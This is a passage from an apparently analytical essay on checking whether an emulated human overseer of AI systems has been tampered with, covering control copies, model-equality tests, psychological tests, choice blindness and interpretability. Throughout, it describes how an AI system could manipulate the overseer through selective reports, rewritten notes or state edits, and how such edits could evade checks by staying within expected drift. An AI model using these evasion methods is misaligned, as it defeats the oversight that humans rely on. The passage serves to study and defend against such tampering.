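| One-sided evidence from the supervised AI | Disagree | Agree |

Briefing the copies helps most when good evidence explains the overseer's change. It doesn't show whether the change came from a state edit or from a skill that nobody can teach in four hours, such as recognising a subtly evasive answer. It also doesn't show whether the change came from honest learning or manipulated inputs, because a briefing can pass the manipulation on to the copies.

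For example, an AI system might run 100 safety tests, pass 60, and send the overseer only those results. Four honest writers would then summarise a perfect record, and all 24 copies might approve. The summaries might even be more convincing than the original reports, since a writer could leave out small oddities that would have made a careful reader suspicious.

### Control copies and their arithmetic

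A stronger design lets the copies gain experience. On the overseer's first day, the checker starts, say, 20 other copies from the same snapshot. These controls do similar work for the same amount of subjective time, but with separate hardware, staff and security. They also learn, tire and change their minds, so the differences among them give a direct estimate of expected drift.

At the end of the year, all 21 judge the same set of cases, and the checker counts how many verdicts each has changed since the first day. Suppose the controls changed between 45 and 80 verdicts and the overseer changed 95. If nobody has tampered with the overseer and nothing else sets it apart, each of the 21 was equally likely to move furthest. Chance alone would therefore put the overseer ahead of all 20 controls 1 time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. More generally, if k of the n controls moved at least as far as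 the overseer, the probability of the overseer ranking that high by chance is at most

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With 20 controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/21, however much the overseer has changed. To meet a standard of 1 in 1,000, the checker needs 999 controls.

At $70 million per subjective year, 20 controls would cost $1.4 billion and 999 would cost about $70 billion. By the 2026 memo's estimate, 1% of the world's AI chips could run about twenty emulations, so running the overseer and 999 controls at the same time would take half of them. Running 20 controls one after another would require far fewer chips but take four years, during which the overseer might approve thousands more requests.

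A checker can get a smaller p from 20 controls by assuming a distribution for drift. Suppose the controls changed 60 verdicts on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the overseer changed 100. If the numbers of changes are normally distributed, the test statistic is 40 / (10√(1 + 1/20)), or about 3.9, and the probability of a result at least that high is about 1 in 2,000. But 20 copies provide little evidence about rare events. If one copy in a hundred has an experience that transforms its outlook, a group of 20 will contain no such copy 82% of the time, and the checker would then underestimate how far an untampered overseer can move.

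Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. If a checker used the 1-in-21 standard every month and the results were independent, 44% of years would include at least one false alarm. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a method based on betting that controls this for language models. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and keeps betting that the current model behaves differently from a trusted earlier version. The odds are set so that the bets make no profit on average if the two behave alike. In that case, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks.

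Richter and colleagues tested the method on three language models after gradually removing their safety training. It detected even the least altered versions of one model almost 80% of the time, and it raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. But two untampered copies of a person would differ slightly after a year, and enough bets would expose that harmless difference. The method allows for this with a tolerance ε, dividing the return on each bet by e^ε so that betting on small differences isn't profitable. A checker would still need control copies to choose a sensible ε.

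### What the overseer and its controls must share

The 1-in-21 calculation assumes that the overseer and its controls are exchangeable, meaning that without tampering, swapping their labels would not change the probabilities. The best way to achieve this is to start all 21 copies, draw lots to choose the overseer, and distribute the cases at random. The calculation then allows for luck in which cases a copy receives, because every copy has the same chance of getting, for example, a file that exposes an AI system's deception and makes its reader much more suspicious.

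Ordinary management could easily break this assumption. If the operators send the hardest cases to the overseer, it may legitimately change more than the controls do. Controls that know their verdicts have no consequences may take less care. If the controls talk to each other but not to the overseer, their opinions may converge and make the overseer look unusual. Securing the controls separately to protect them from an adversary also makes them less similar to the overseer, because they then have different colleagues and computers.

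The operators could give the controls real cases, which would make their motives more alike and recover some of the cost. Each control would then also be an overseer. But if the checker suspects all 21, ranking them by how far they have moved isn't enough, because one will always have moved furthest. The supervised AI systems could also influence every copy.

The comparison can fail completely if an influence reaches all the copies. If an AI system sends one-sided reports to all 21, or an intruder corrupts a simulator update that they all receive, the whole group may become more lenient. The overseer could then change 120 verdicts and still rank in the middle of the group.

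To detect such an influence, the checker could expose only some of the controls to it. Shulman imagines experiments that teach many copies of an emulation by different methods and compare the results, and a similar experiment could measure persuasion. Ten randomly chosen controls could read the AI's explanations, while the other ten see only its code and independent measurements. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten copies from 20, so if the explanations had no effect, the chance that every reader would end up more lenient than every non-reader would be 1 in 184,756. That result would be strong evidence that the explanations caused the leniency, but the checker would still have to find out whether the explanations had informed the readers or misled them.

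An adversary could also attack the controls. If the checker flags the overseer only when it has moved further than all 20, an adversary can protect a corrupted overseer by making one control move further. The checker could instead flag the overseer whenever it is among the three copies that moved furthest. The adversary would then have to corrupt three controls, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 3 in 21, or 14%. Returning it to 5% would take 59 controls.

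### Tests of whether a language model matches its reference

Nobody can try these comparisons on an emulated person yet. The nearest experiments test commercial language models, where customers can't see which model wrote the text they receive. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper model or a compressed version of the advertised one. An auditor with a trusted copy of the advertised model can give the same prompts to that copy and to the provider's service, then compare the answers.

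Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a statistical comparison of two samples. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where the text matches. The distance between the samples is then

D = (average similarity within the reference sample) + (average similarity within the provider's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

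If both samples come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two samples and recalculate it. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting the alterations that Gao and colleagues tried. In the summer of 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes such tests, which compare a model's range of outputs with a reference, from checks that use a shared random seed. Comparison with control copies differs from replay in much the same way.

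Later tests are cheaper and can detect very small changes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x" and compared the probabilities they gave to possible next pieces of text. This could reveal a single step of further training, although one efficient training technique remained hard to detect. The test was cheap enough to run on 189 services every hour for more than four months. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used only the output text, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. They chose prompts for which a model has more than one top choice of next word, so that a slight change to the model can alter which word it produces. A checker could similarly choose cases on which fresh copies split evenly, but an untampered overseer's answers would also vary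 most on those cases.

Such sensitivity is a drawback if the mind is supposed to learn. Gao and colleagues trained a model briefly on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time even though it used only continuations of Wikipedia text. A similarly sensitive test would probably flag every overseer after a year of honest work. In their 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues deliberately did not try to distinguish between sources of change.

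Auditors of language models face a milder form of this problem, because honest providers also alter a model's behaviour. Many add hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the customer's question. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with and without each of three system prompts, one of which was a single space. The test from *Model Equality Testing* wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The method in *AgentProv*, which records which tool a model chooses when several would do the job equally well, gave one false alarm and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. An overseer's decisions about whether to order a second review may likewise be a steadier measure than the wording of its explanations.

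*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, uses something close to a range of expected drift. Its test runs the advertised model with 16 to 19 combinations of settings that an honest provider might use, counts the unusual answers under each, and sets the threshold high enough to allow for all of them. Across 26 services that the paper classed as honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7%. But when the combinations left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers. A range that omits one legitimate cause of change can therefore implicate an honest party.

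A wider range makes real changes harder to detect. Mei and colleagues recalibrated two older tests, including the one from *Model Equality Testing*, to accept the same honest settings. Neither then detected a provider that answered 10% of 200 requests with a cheaper model. Their own test detected models from a different family at least 99% of the time, but it detected the previous release of the advertised model only 0% to 69% of the time, depending on the service and the type of request. An edited overseer would presumably resemble its original more closely than one release of a model resembles the next.

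*KBF* (2026) reports better results from using the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. The method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, a test with a 17% false-alarm rate would still have a 5% chance of raising none. The fingerprint would also suit an overseer badly, because an overseer acquires knowledge as part of its job.

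Most of these auditors look for substitutions meant to save money, which are worthwhile only if they affect many requests. Wang and colleagues found that a provider could escape detection by sending half the requests to the genuine model, but would lose much of the saving. But an AI system trying to get one dangerous request approved could leave almost all of an overseer's other judgments unchanged.

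The auditors also have a reference that stays relevant. They can test an honest provider's likely settings in advance, whereas an overseer may change its mind because of events that nobody predicted. They can also collect thousands of separate answers from a model that doesn't remember earlier questions, while an overseer's verdicts all come from one continuous life. If a discovery makes an overseer stricter, it might change 200 of its verdicts on a list of 1,000 cases. A test that shuffled those verdicts as if they were independent would count one discovery as 200 pieces of evidence. Adding another thousand cases would measure the overseer's opinions more precisely, but the checker would need more untampered controls to find out how often such a copy changes that much.

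## Psychological consistency tests

A checker could also examine the traits, memories and principles behind an overseer's opinions, using tests that psychologists already give to people. More test cases would only measure more of the opinions themselves.

Trait questionnaires are the simplest consistency tests. The scanned person fills one in before the scan, the overseer fills in the same one a year later, and the checker compares the scores for caution or trust. Linssen and Koene say that such a test should be reliable, giving consistent results on any day and with any examiner, and valid, measuring what its designers intended. They add that a test's norms are likely to mislead when the test-taker comes from a different culture than the people who supplied them. An emulation would be further from those norms than any human. For example, a question about restless nights that might measure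 anxiety in a person might instead detect a fault in an emulation's simulated sleep cycle.

Moral judgments are harder to compare across a year, because people waver and learn. Matched cases avoid part of this problem. The checker writes two versions of a request that differ only in the name of the AI system submitting it, and compares the verdicts. An overseer that has become more lenient will approve more of both versions, whereas one that an AI system has edited in its own favour will treat them differently. Suppose the overseer gives different verdicts within 30 of 200 pairs, and 24 of those favour system A. If the name made no difference, a split at least that favourable to A would occur by chance about once in 1,400 tries. But an honest overseer may have learned that system A is more careful than the others, so the checker still has to ask why the name matters.

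The checker can compare the overseer's autobiographical memories with outside evidence. Relatives and diaries can confirm childhood events, and the log covers the overseer's working life. If the overseer can't remember reading a logged file that exposed an AI system's deception, the checker should find out why. Ordinary forgetting is possible, though less likely for an event that changed how the overseer works. An intruder who altered only the overseer's values would leave these memories intact.

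The checker can also compare the overseer's principles with its verdicts, which doesn't require an earlier score. The overseer writes down its rules for approving requests, and independent readers apply them to its last 500 cases. A narrow edit could change the verdicts and leave the rules intact, creating a mismatch. But people often break their own rules without any tampering, and an overseer that noticed the mismatch might rewrite the rule.

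### How large a change has to be

Scores on all these tests vary from one sitting to the next, even when the person hasn't changed. Jacobson and Truax (1991), in *Clinical Significance*, proposed a reliable change index to decide whether a psychotherapy patient's score had moved by more than this variation:

RC = (x₂ − x₁) / S_diff, where S_diff = s × √2 × √(1 − r)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the earlier and later scores, s is the standard deviation of scores across people, and r is the test's reliability, which researchers often estimate as the correlation between two sittings. The typical error in one score is s√(1 − r), and the √2 accounts for the error in both scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, measurement error alone will push RC beyond 1.96 in either direction less than 5% of the time. In Jacobson and Truax's example, s is 7.5 and r is 0.80, so S_diff is 4.74. A patient whose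 score rises from 32.5 to 47.5 has an RC of 3.16, which is very unlikely without a real change.

Suppose a caution scale has an average of 50, a standard deviation of 10 and a retest reliability of 0.8. The standard error of the difference between two scores, S_diff, is then 6.32, so a change of less than 1.96 × 6.32, or about 12.4 points, can't be distinguished from measurement error. An overseer could fall from 60 to 50, from more cautious than 84% of people to average, without the checker being confident that its caution had changed.

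The 12.4-point threshold also doesn't account for legitimate drift. If the scores of untampered copies would change with a standard deviation of 8 points over a decade, the threshold becomes 1.96 × √(6.32² + 8²), or about 20 points.

Jacobson and Truax also considered the patient's final score. If patients average 40 and healthy people 60, they would want a recovered patient to score above 50 as well as to have changed reliably. An overseer's employers could similarly set a minimum level of caution to help them decide whether the overseer was still fit for its job, but an edited overseer could stay above that minimum.

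The index also depends on a good estimate of reliability. Ferrer-Urbina, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of false positive and false negative rates of two indices*, simulated groups of people whose average score had not changed. In groups of 25 with normally distributed scores, the index flagged 14% to 30% of people, depending on how strongly the questions measured a common trait. The cutoff of 1.65 in either direction would flag about 10% of unchanged people even with the right reliability. One likely reason for the excess is that researchers often estimate reliability from how well a test's questions agree in a single sitting, which tends to give a higher figure than retesting and so makes measurement error look too small. The index also missed a real shift of half a standard deviation 58% to 79% of the time.

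### Fifty tests at once

A thorough checker would measure many traits, but each added test increases the chance of a false alarm. If 50 independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, an untampered overseer will fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Real test scores are correlated, because one bad night could lower twenty of them together. The true probability would therefore be somewhat lower, but still far too high.

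The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the 50 tests then gets a rate of 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the tests overlap. But the correction raises the threshold on the caution scale from 12.4 points to 20.8, which cuts a single test's chance of detecting a real 15-point fall from 66% to 18%.

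A checker worried about many small changes could instead square the 50 indices and add them up. With independent, normally distributed errors, the total for an unchanged mind averages 50 and exceeds 67.5 only 5% of the time. If an edit moved all 50 traits by 5 points, the total would exceed 67.5 about 80% of the time, whereas the corrected individual tests would detect the edit only about a quarter of the time. If the edit moved one trait by 25 points, the individual tests would detect it about 75% of the time and the total roughly 40%. An adversary who knew which method the checker used could choose the kind of edit it detects poorly. The checker can use both methods, each with half the acceptable false-alarm rate, though this slightly raises the threshold for each.

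### Testing a copy and then restoring it

People usually do better on a test the second time because of practice. *Cognitive Sequelae of Silent Ischemic Lesions Following Carotid Artery Stenting*, which tested patients before and after treatment of a neck artery, corrected for this by subtracting a control group's average improvement from each patient's change. It divided the result by the standard error and counted anything above 1 or below −1 as a reliable change, which would flag about a third of unchanged patients if the errors were normally distributed. The correction also assumes that everyone benefits equally from practice.

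With an emulation, the checker can avoid practice effects. It saves the overseer's state at the end of a working day, starts a test copy from that state, gives it the questions, and deletes the copy or restores it to the saved state for another test. The overseer never sees the questions, so an intruder can't find them in its memory. To get them, the intruder would have to break into the testing computers, which the operators can keep separate.

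Repeated runs also reduce measurement error. If the checker averages 25 independent runs of a test for the first-day snapshot and 25 for the overseer's current state, the 12.4-point threshold falls to about 2.5 points. For an hour-long test run at five times real time, the 50 runs would cost about $400,000. However, runs from the same saved state are only partly independent. Different random numbers would vary small details of each copy's thinking, but if the overseer was irritable when the operators saved its state, all 25 copies would start out irritable. The checker should therefore use states saved on several different days.

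A checker can also ask the same question under many conditions. To test whether a verdict depends on the request's author, the time of day or the case that came before, it can choose two options for each and give each of the eight combinations to a different group of copies. A living person who answered all eight versions would recognise the request by the second and might try to be consistent, but the copies can't do this because each sees only one version.

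An edited overseer might behave well whenever it recognised a test. The staged situations that Shulman suggests would make tests harder to recognise, since a copy restored to an ordinary workday could receive the test request in its usual queue. But an adversary could design an edit that has no effect until a particular phrase appears in a request, and no number of realistic tests would reveal it unless one of them included that phrase.

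### Whether the overseer would notice

Experiments on choice blindness cast some doubt on whether an overseer would notice if somebody replaced one of its opinions. In the original version, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Participants reported only 13% of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In many of the other cases, they gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

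The effect extends to opinions that people might be expected to know well. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers about moral principles or current moral controversies. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and participants often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just written. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment during a Swedish election campaign that altered people's answers on issues dividing the two main coalitions. Participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

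For an overseer, it matters more whether such a mistake lasts. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked 140 people at a Swedish university to mark their agreement with 12 political proposals on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant, two of which the program had moved to the other side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected 48% of the altered ones. A week later they rated the same proposals again. For the altered answers they had accepted, 41% of the new ratings were on the opposite side of the scale from their original opinion, compared with 12% for unaltered answers.

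That comparison exaggerates the effect somewhat, because people were less confident about the answers they failed to correct, which may have made those answers easier to shift anyway. Counting every altered answer, corrected or not, removes the problem. By that count, about 26% had changed sides after a week, still more than twice the 12% for unaltered answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the findings.

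Half of the participants in the first experiment also had to explain their answers aloud. When they accepted an altered answer, their opinions shifted further than those of participants who only read the answer out. Similarly, an overseer questioned about a suspicious verdict might come to believe it more strongly by defending it, so it would be safer for a checker to question a test copy.

Other researchers have found weaker effects. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) observed no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants were also less confident about altered answers than unaltered ones, even when they didn't report the alteration.

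Grassi and colleagues go further and question whether people are blind to the swaps at all. They had 41 participants choose between pairs of photographs, and in 8 of 30 trials they then showed the rejected photograph as the chosen one. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time and correctly picked out 84% after the experimenters told them about the swaps. Many said they had noticed but thought they had pressed the wrong key, or that the swap was part of the experiment. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened on swaps they hadn't reported at the time. For the few swaps they never identified, the widening was not statistically significant, but there were only 16 usable recordings. Having eight swaps and five seconds to look at each picture made noticing easier than in some earlier experiments.

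An overseer might notice a discrepancy and explain it away. Operators can reduce this risk by asking directly and regularly whether anything seemed odd, and by treating false alarms as harmless. They could also look for signs of surprise in the overseer's simulated brain.

In all these experiments, researchers falsified a record of a person's answer without altering the person's brain. The closest equivalent for an overseer is input manipulation, such as an AI system rewriting the overseer's notes on old cases so that the overseer believes it was always lenient. Signed notes would prevent that. A state edit could be harder to notice, because it might also remove the original opinion, leaving the overseer nothing to compare the new one with. But an edit to a strongly held value might conflict with so many memories that the overseer would become suspicious. The experiments don't show how people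 would react to such an edit, since the alterations people tended to miss concerned opinions they held less confidently.

The overseer's own report is still useful, mostly when the overseer notices something wrong. Suppose half of tampered overseers would report something strange over a given period, but only 2% of untampered ones would. A report would then multiply the odds of tampering by 25, while silence would only cut them by about half. Silence would be even weaker evidence if the intruder could also stop the overseer from feeling that something was strange.

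### Memories of things that never happened

Experiments on mice give a checker some reason to doubt that false memories behave differently from real ones. In *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019) used light to switch on chosen nerve cells. According to Scientific American's *A Successful Artificial Memory Has Been Created*, they first gave mice real electric shocks while stimulating the cells that normally respond to a cherry-blossom smell. The mice later avoided the real smell, which they had not smelled during training. The researchers then replaced the shock too, by stimulating a pathway that makes an experience unpleasant, and mice learned to avoid the smell without having experienced either the smell or a shock. Stimulating a reward pathway instead made mice prefer the smell.

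The artificial memory resembled a natural one. It formed only if the two kinds of stimulation occurred together, and it was specific to the smell. It also engaged brain circuits that overlapped with those of a real memory, and the mice needed the same part of the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, to act on it. A checker who looked only at which circuits were active might therefore be unable to tell the two apart.

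However, Vetere and colleagues created the memory by supplying false signals for the mice to learn from, rather than by writing it directly into the synapses. The experiment is therefore closer to feeding an emulation false sensations than to changing its stored values. The memory was also a single association between a smell and something good or bad. A false memory of a meeting would need people, words and a place in the overseer's life, all of which the overseer could check against other memories. Mice also can't report whether a memory feels strange.

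Stored memories can also be changed more directly. In 2025, *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression* reported that altering the chemical marks at a single gene site in the cells that held a memory reversibly changed how strongly mice acted on what they had learned. The researchers tested only one site in one brain region, using one task and male mice. The experiment suggests that someone could weaken a lesson without deleting it, which a test of autobiographical memory might not detect. For example, an emulated overseer might remember the AI system's deception but no longer respond to it with caution.

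Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments in which he added the pattern for a concept to a language model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A language model is a distant analogy for an emulated person, and the injections temporarily changed its activity without changing its stored values. But the model missed most of the injections even though it had been warned, as an overseer would be, that somebody might interfere.

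### Reading internal activity

A checker could look at an overseer's simulated neurons while it answers, instead of relying on what it reports. Forethought suggests that an institution could use such tools to detect thoughts that show doubt about its original principles. But a sound overseer should sometimes have such doubts, and skilled tampering might leave none to detect. According to Linssen and Koene, nobody can yet read the meaning of neurons' signals in general, although an emulation would make those signals much easier to record.

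Language models offer a partial analogy, because researchers can already read some character traits from their internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues had a model answer questions under instructions that brought out a trait, such as flattery, and again under instructions that suppressed it. The persona vector is the average activity in the first set of answers minus the average in the second. Suppose a model's activity consisted of only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) when it flattered and (1, 2) when it didn't. The vector would be (4, 0), so only the first number would matter. An answer with activity (4, 7) would look fairly flattering, whatever its wording.

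Chen and colleagues found that shifts along these vectors correlated strongly with changes in a model's character after further training. A checker could try something similar with an emulation. It could record the activity of copies of the first-day snapshot as they read plainly suspicious and plainly harmless requests, and find the difference between the two. It could then measure how much of that difference remained when the overseer read a suspicious request. If the overseer said it was wary but showed little of the usual activity, the checker would have reason to investigate, provided it had already allowed for representational drift.

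This would reveal a change that the overseer didn't report, but not its cause. In *Persona Vectors*, the shifts accompanied both intended and unintended changes. A model's character can also change without further training. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character. The models often moved away from it in conversations about their own nature or with emotionally vulnerable users. Similarly, a difficult week of work could change an overseer's state of mind without tampering.

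An edit may also leave no obviously foreign activity for a checker to find. In *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025) used light to stimulate cells in the mouse hippocampus that had taken part in a memory. Other cells adjusted their firing in response, and pairs of cells kept their usual relationships, so the network produced its usual kind of activity instead of copying the imposed pattern. The stimulation was brief and not a lasting edit, but if an emulated brain absorbed an edit in the same way, its activity might look like that of a person who had changed their mind.

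Lu and colleagues also found that they could stabilise a model by keeping its activity within its usual range along the axis. Operators could do the same to an overseer, for example by preventing its measured suspicion from falling below the first-day level. That could block some edits, but it would also stop the overseer from becoming less suspicious when the evidence supported it. The limit would be a permanent edit to how the overseer thinks, and an intruder who gained control of it could adjust the overseer's suspicion without changing any synapses.

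## Why an edit can hide inside expected drift

A limit that stopped an overseer's suspicion from ever falling would also stop it from learning, and every other check on its mind has a similar problem. Questionnaires, comparisons with fresh copies and readings of internal activity all have to leave room for change that nobody engineered, and an adversary could use that room. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

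1. A usable test must tolerate natural change.
2. Some harmful edits have effects within that tolerance.
3. An adversary may know roughly where the tolerance lies.
4. So some harmful edits will pass the test.

The same reasoning applies to input manipulation. The conclusion doesn't imply that most edits would pass, or that an edit that passes one test would pass them all. Knowing the tolerance only makes an adversary more likely to succeed, since one who knew nothing about it might stay within it by luck. But there are serious objections to each premise, and how much an adversary could change undetected depends on how well the premises withstand them.

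### How much a test has to tolerate

Nuclear inspectors have long worked with a test that has to put up with harmless discrepancies, which makes their work a useful analogy. A plant that handles plutonium should be able to account for all of it. Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, define the material balance for a period as

MB = I_begin + T_in − T_out − I_end

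Here I_begin and I_end are the amounts in stock at the beginning and end, and T_in and T_out are the amounts that came in and went out. The balance would be zero with perfect measurements and no theft, but measurement errors mean it almost never is, even when nothing has been stolen. The inspectors therefore estimate the standard deviation of the balance and raise an alarm only when the balance exceeds two to three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a theft of one standard deviation would set off the alarm 16% of the time with a limit of two standard deviations, and about 2% of the time with a limit of three.

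The limit also has to allow for uncertainty about the size of the errors. Burr and colleagues consider inspectors who estimate it from ten measurements in each of three earlier periods. In theory, a limit of 1.65 standard deviations gives 5% false alarms. But if the errors common to a whole period are as large as those that vary from item to item, there is only a 38% chance that the real false-alarm rate is 5% or less. To be 99% sure of keeping the rate at or below 5%, the inspectors have to raise the limit to 2.94 standard deviations.

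A checker who estimates expected drift from 20 control copies is in much the same position. In the earlier example, the controls changed 60 verdicts on average, with a standard deviation of 10. If those figures were exact, a limit of 76 verdicts would give about 5% false alarms. For 20 observations, Burr and colleagues give a multiplier of 2.81 to be 99% sure of keeping false alarms to that rate, which raises the limit to 88. The checker's uncertainty about how much honest overseers drift therefore gives the adversary room for 12 more changed verdicts.

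An experiment on language models shows that a test loose enough to allow legitimate change can also miss a deliberate alteration. Richter and colleagues gave five copies of a Llama 3 model further training on ordinary tasks and measured how far each had moved from the original in the toxicity of its answers. They also measured a version trained to refuse fewer requests. One of the five ordinary copies, whose training included detecting stereotypes and turning code into text, moved further than the version trained to refuse less. A tolerance wide enough to accept that copy would also have accepted the deliberately altered model. With a tolerance about a twentieth as wide as the altered model's distance, the test flagged all five ordinary copies every time. Measuring refusals instead of toxicity might have separated the two kinds of training better, so the choice of measure matters as much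 as the tolerance.

A good objection is that exact replay needs no tolerance for drift, so an edit to the emulation's state can't pass as drift. The argument that edits can hide in expected drift therefore applies only to manipulated inputs, periods nobody reran, and runs the hardware can't reproduce exactly.

### Whether an edit that small does harm

Employers who set a limit of 88 changed verdicts are prepared to keep honest overseers who have changed that many. It's not obvious why an edited overseer who has changed no more verdicts than that should be more dangerous. If 88 changed verdicts could lead to a disaster, the employers have a problem even without an adversary. They should base the limit on how much change is safe as well as on how much is normal.

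However, the number of changed verdicts is a poor measure of harm. Suppose the 1,000 test cases cover 20 kinds of request, with 50 cases of each, and an honest overseer changes about three verdicts of each kind in a year. An edited overseer changes 15 more, all from refusal to approval and all on requests for access to outside networks. Its total is about 75, well under the limit, even though it now judges about a third of the network requests differently. A checker who counted those requests separately would find about 18 changes where three are normal, and would have good reason to investigate.

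If the checker counted every kind of request separately, it would have to run many more tests and either accept more false alarms or raise each limit. A reasonable compromise is to count separately only the few kinds of request whose approval could do serious damage. This reduces the room for harmful edits, but only where the checker has correctly foreseen what could do damage. Tests on a sample of situations can also miss a change that appears only in rare ones, and Richter and colleagues say they did not design their method for such isolated changes.

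Tampering can also do more harm than honest drift of the same size because it can push several overseers the same way. Forethought suggests having many minds with slightly different backgrounds judge a question independently, then taking a majority vote to eliminate random drift. If each of five overseers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a request, a majority approves it less than 1% of the time. But if one AI system's reports have influenced all five so similarly that they always err together, the majority approves it 10% of the time. Testing any one overseer would show no difference, because each still has a 10% chance of being wrong. Employers can therefore tolerate more honest drift than tampering, but a limit based only on the size of the change has to allow the same amount of both.

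### Whether secrecy removes the danger

An adversary can deliberately stay within a limit only if it has some idea where the limit is, so the checker can keep the questions secret, put them to test copies, and change them every time. Forethought adds that testers at least as capable as the mind they are testing can work out how it might recognise a test, then design one that leaves it unsure whether it is being tested. These are good defences against an edit that depends on getting particular answers right.

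The size of the tolerance is harder to keep secret, because it has to be about as wide as expected drift. Anyone who has read the research on drift and knows roughly how serious a false alarm would be could probably estimate the tolerance almost as well as the checker.

A checker can't get around this by choosing the limit at random for each check, because that would make the test worse. Suppose an edit moves a score by one standard deviation of natural change. A fixed limit with 5% false alarms detects it 26% of the time. Now suppose the checker tosses a coin before each check, uses a limit with 10% false alarms on heads, and skips the test on tails. The average false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the checker detects the edit only 19% of the time. If scores are normally distributed, no random mix of limits detects the edit more often than a fixed limit with the same average false-alarm rate.

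Unpredictability is more useful in choosing what to measure. An edit that keeps an overseer's overall leniency normal may still affect how long it spends on a file or which witnesses it believes, and an adversary would have trouble anticipating every such measure. But an edit to one narrow matter leaves most measures unchanged, so unpredictable choices don't help unless at least one of the chosen measures covers that matter.

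### A slow push against a random walk

An overseer may serve for years, which gives the checker time to collect evidence but also gives an adversary time to change the overseer gradually. *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* (Kikuchi, 2017) calls for a "quantitative and timely evaluation system" to detect a similar threat, protracted theft by insiders. A simple model shows how difficult it can be to detect gradual changes to an overseer in time.

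Suppose the checker measures an overseer's leniency every day. Without tampering, the score follows a random walk whose daily steps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s. Because steps in opposite directions partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total change after t days is s√t. Now suppose an adversary's influence also adds 0.1s every day. On a single day, nobody could distinguish this push from ordinary variation. After 100 days, the push adds up to 10s, which equals the natural spread. After 400 days, it adds up to 40s, twice the natural spread of 20s.

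The push eventually shows because it grows in proportion to time, whereas chance variation grows with the square root of time. Suppose the checker makes a single comparison with the original snapshot after t days. To keep false alarms at 5%, the checker flags the overseer only if its score has risen by more than 1.645s√t. To detect the push 90% of the time, the average score of a tampered overseer has to be another 1.282s√t above that limit:

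0.1st = (1.645 + 1.282)s√t

Dividing both sides by 0.1s√t gives √t ≈ 29.3, so t is about 857 days, or two years and four months. A comparison after one year would detect the push about 60% of the time. If s is half a verdict on a list of 1,000 cases, the overseer would be approving about 43 extra requests by day 857, when the checker has a 90% chance of noticing the push.

For a push of size d per day, detection takes about (2.93s/d)² days. Halving the push to 0.05s makes the wait four times as long, or more than nine years. The total effect by then is twice as large, because half the push has continued for four times as long. A weaker influence can therefore do more damage before a checker detects it.

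### Moving references and running totals

After two years of honest work, an overseer may have little in common with its first-day snapshot, so a checker might use a more recent reference. Suppose it compares the overseer each day with the previous day's state. Each comparison then covers one day's natural change plus the push of 0.1s. The probability of a flag is 5% without the push and only about 6% with it, and it doesn't rise on later days because each new reference includes the previous day's tampering.

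Counting the flags helps only a little. Over 857 days, an untampered overseer would get about 43 flags and a tampered one about 52, but chance alone gives the untampered count a standard deviation of about six. A checker who relied on the count and accepted a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the tampering less than half the time.

It is better to add up the measured changes themselves. If the score is 20 on Monday, 21 on Tuesday and 19 on Wednesday, the daily changes are +1 and −2. Their sum is −1, which is the change from Monday to Wednesday. The sum of all the daily changes is therefore the total change since the original snapshot, and checking it again gives a 90% chance of detection after 857 days. The checker can safely use a moving reference as long as it keeps this running total.

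But a plain total is slow to reveal tampering that starts late, because it includes all the natural wandering that came before. If the push begins after five years, the natural spread is already about 43s, and a 90% chance of detection takes about 1,750 more days instead of 857. The statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum test, which is now a standard tool for quality control in factories. The checker updates a total C each day:

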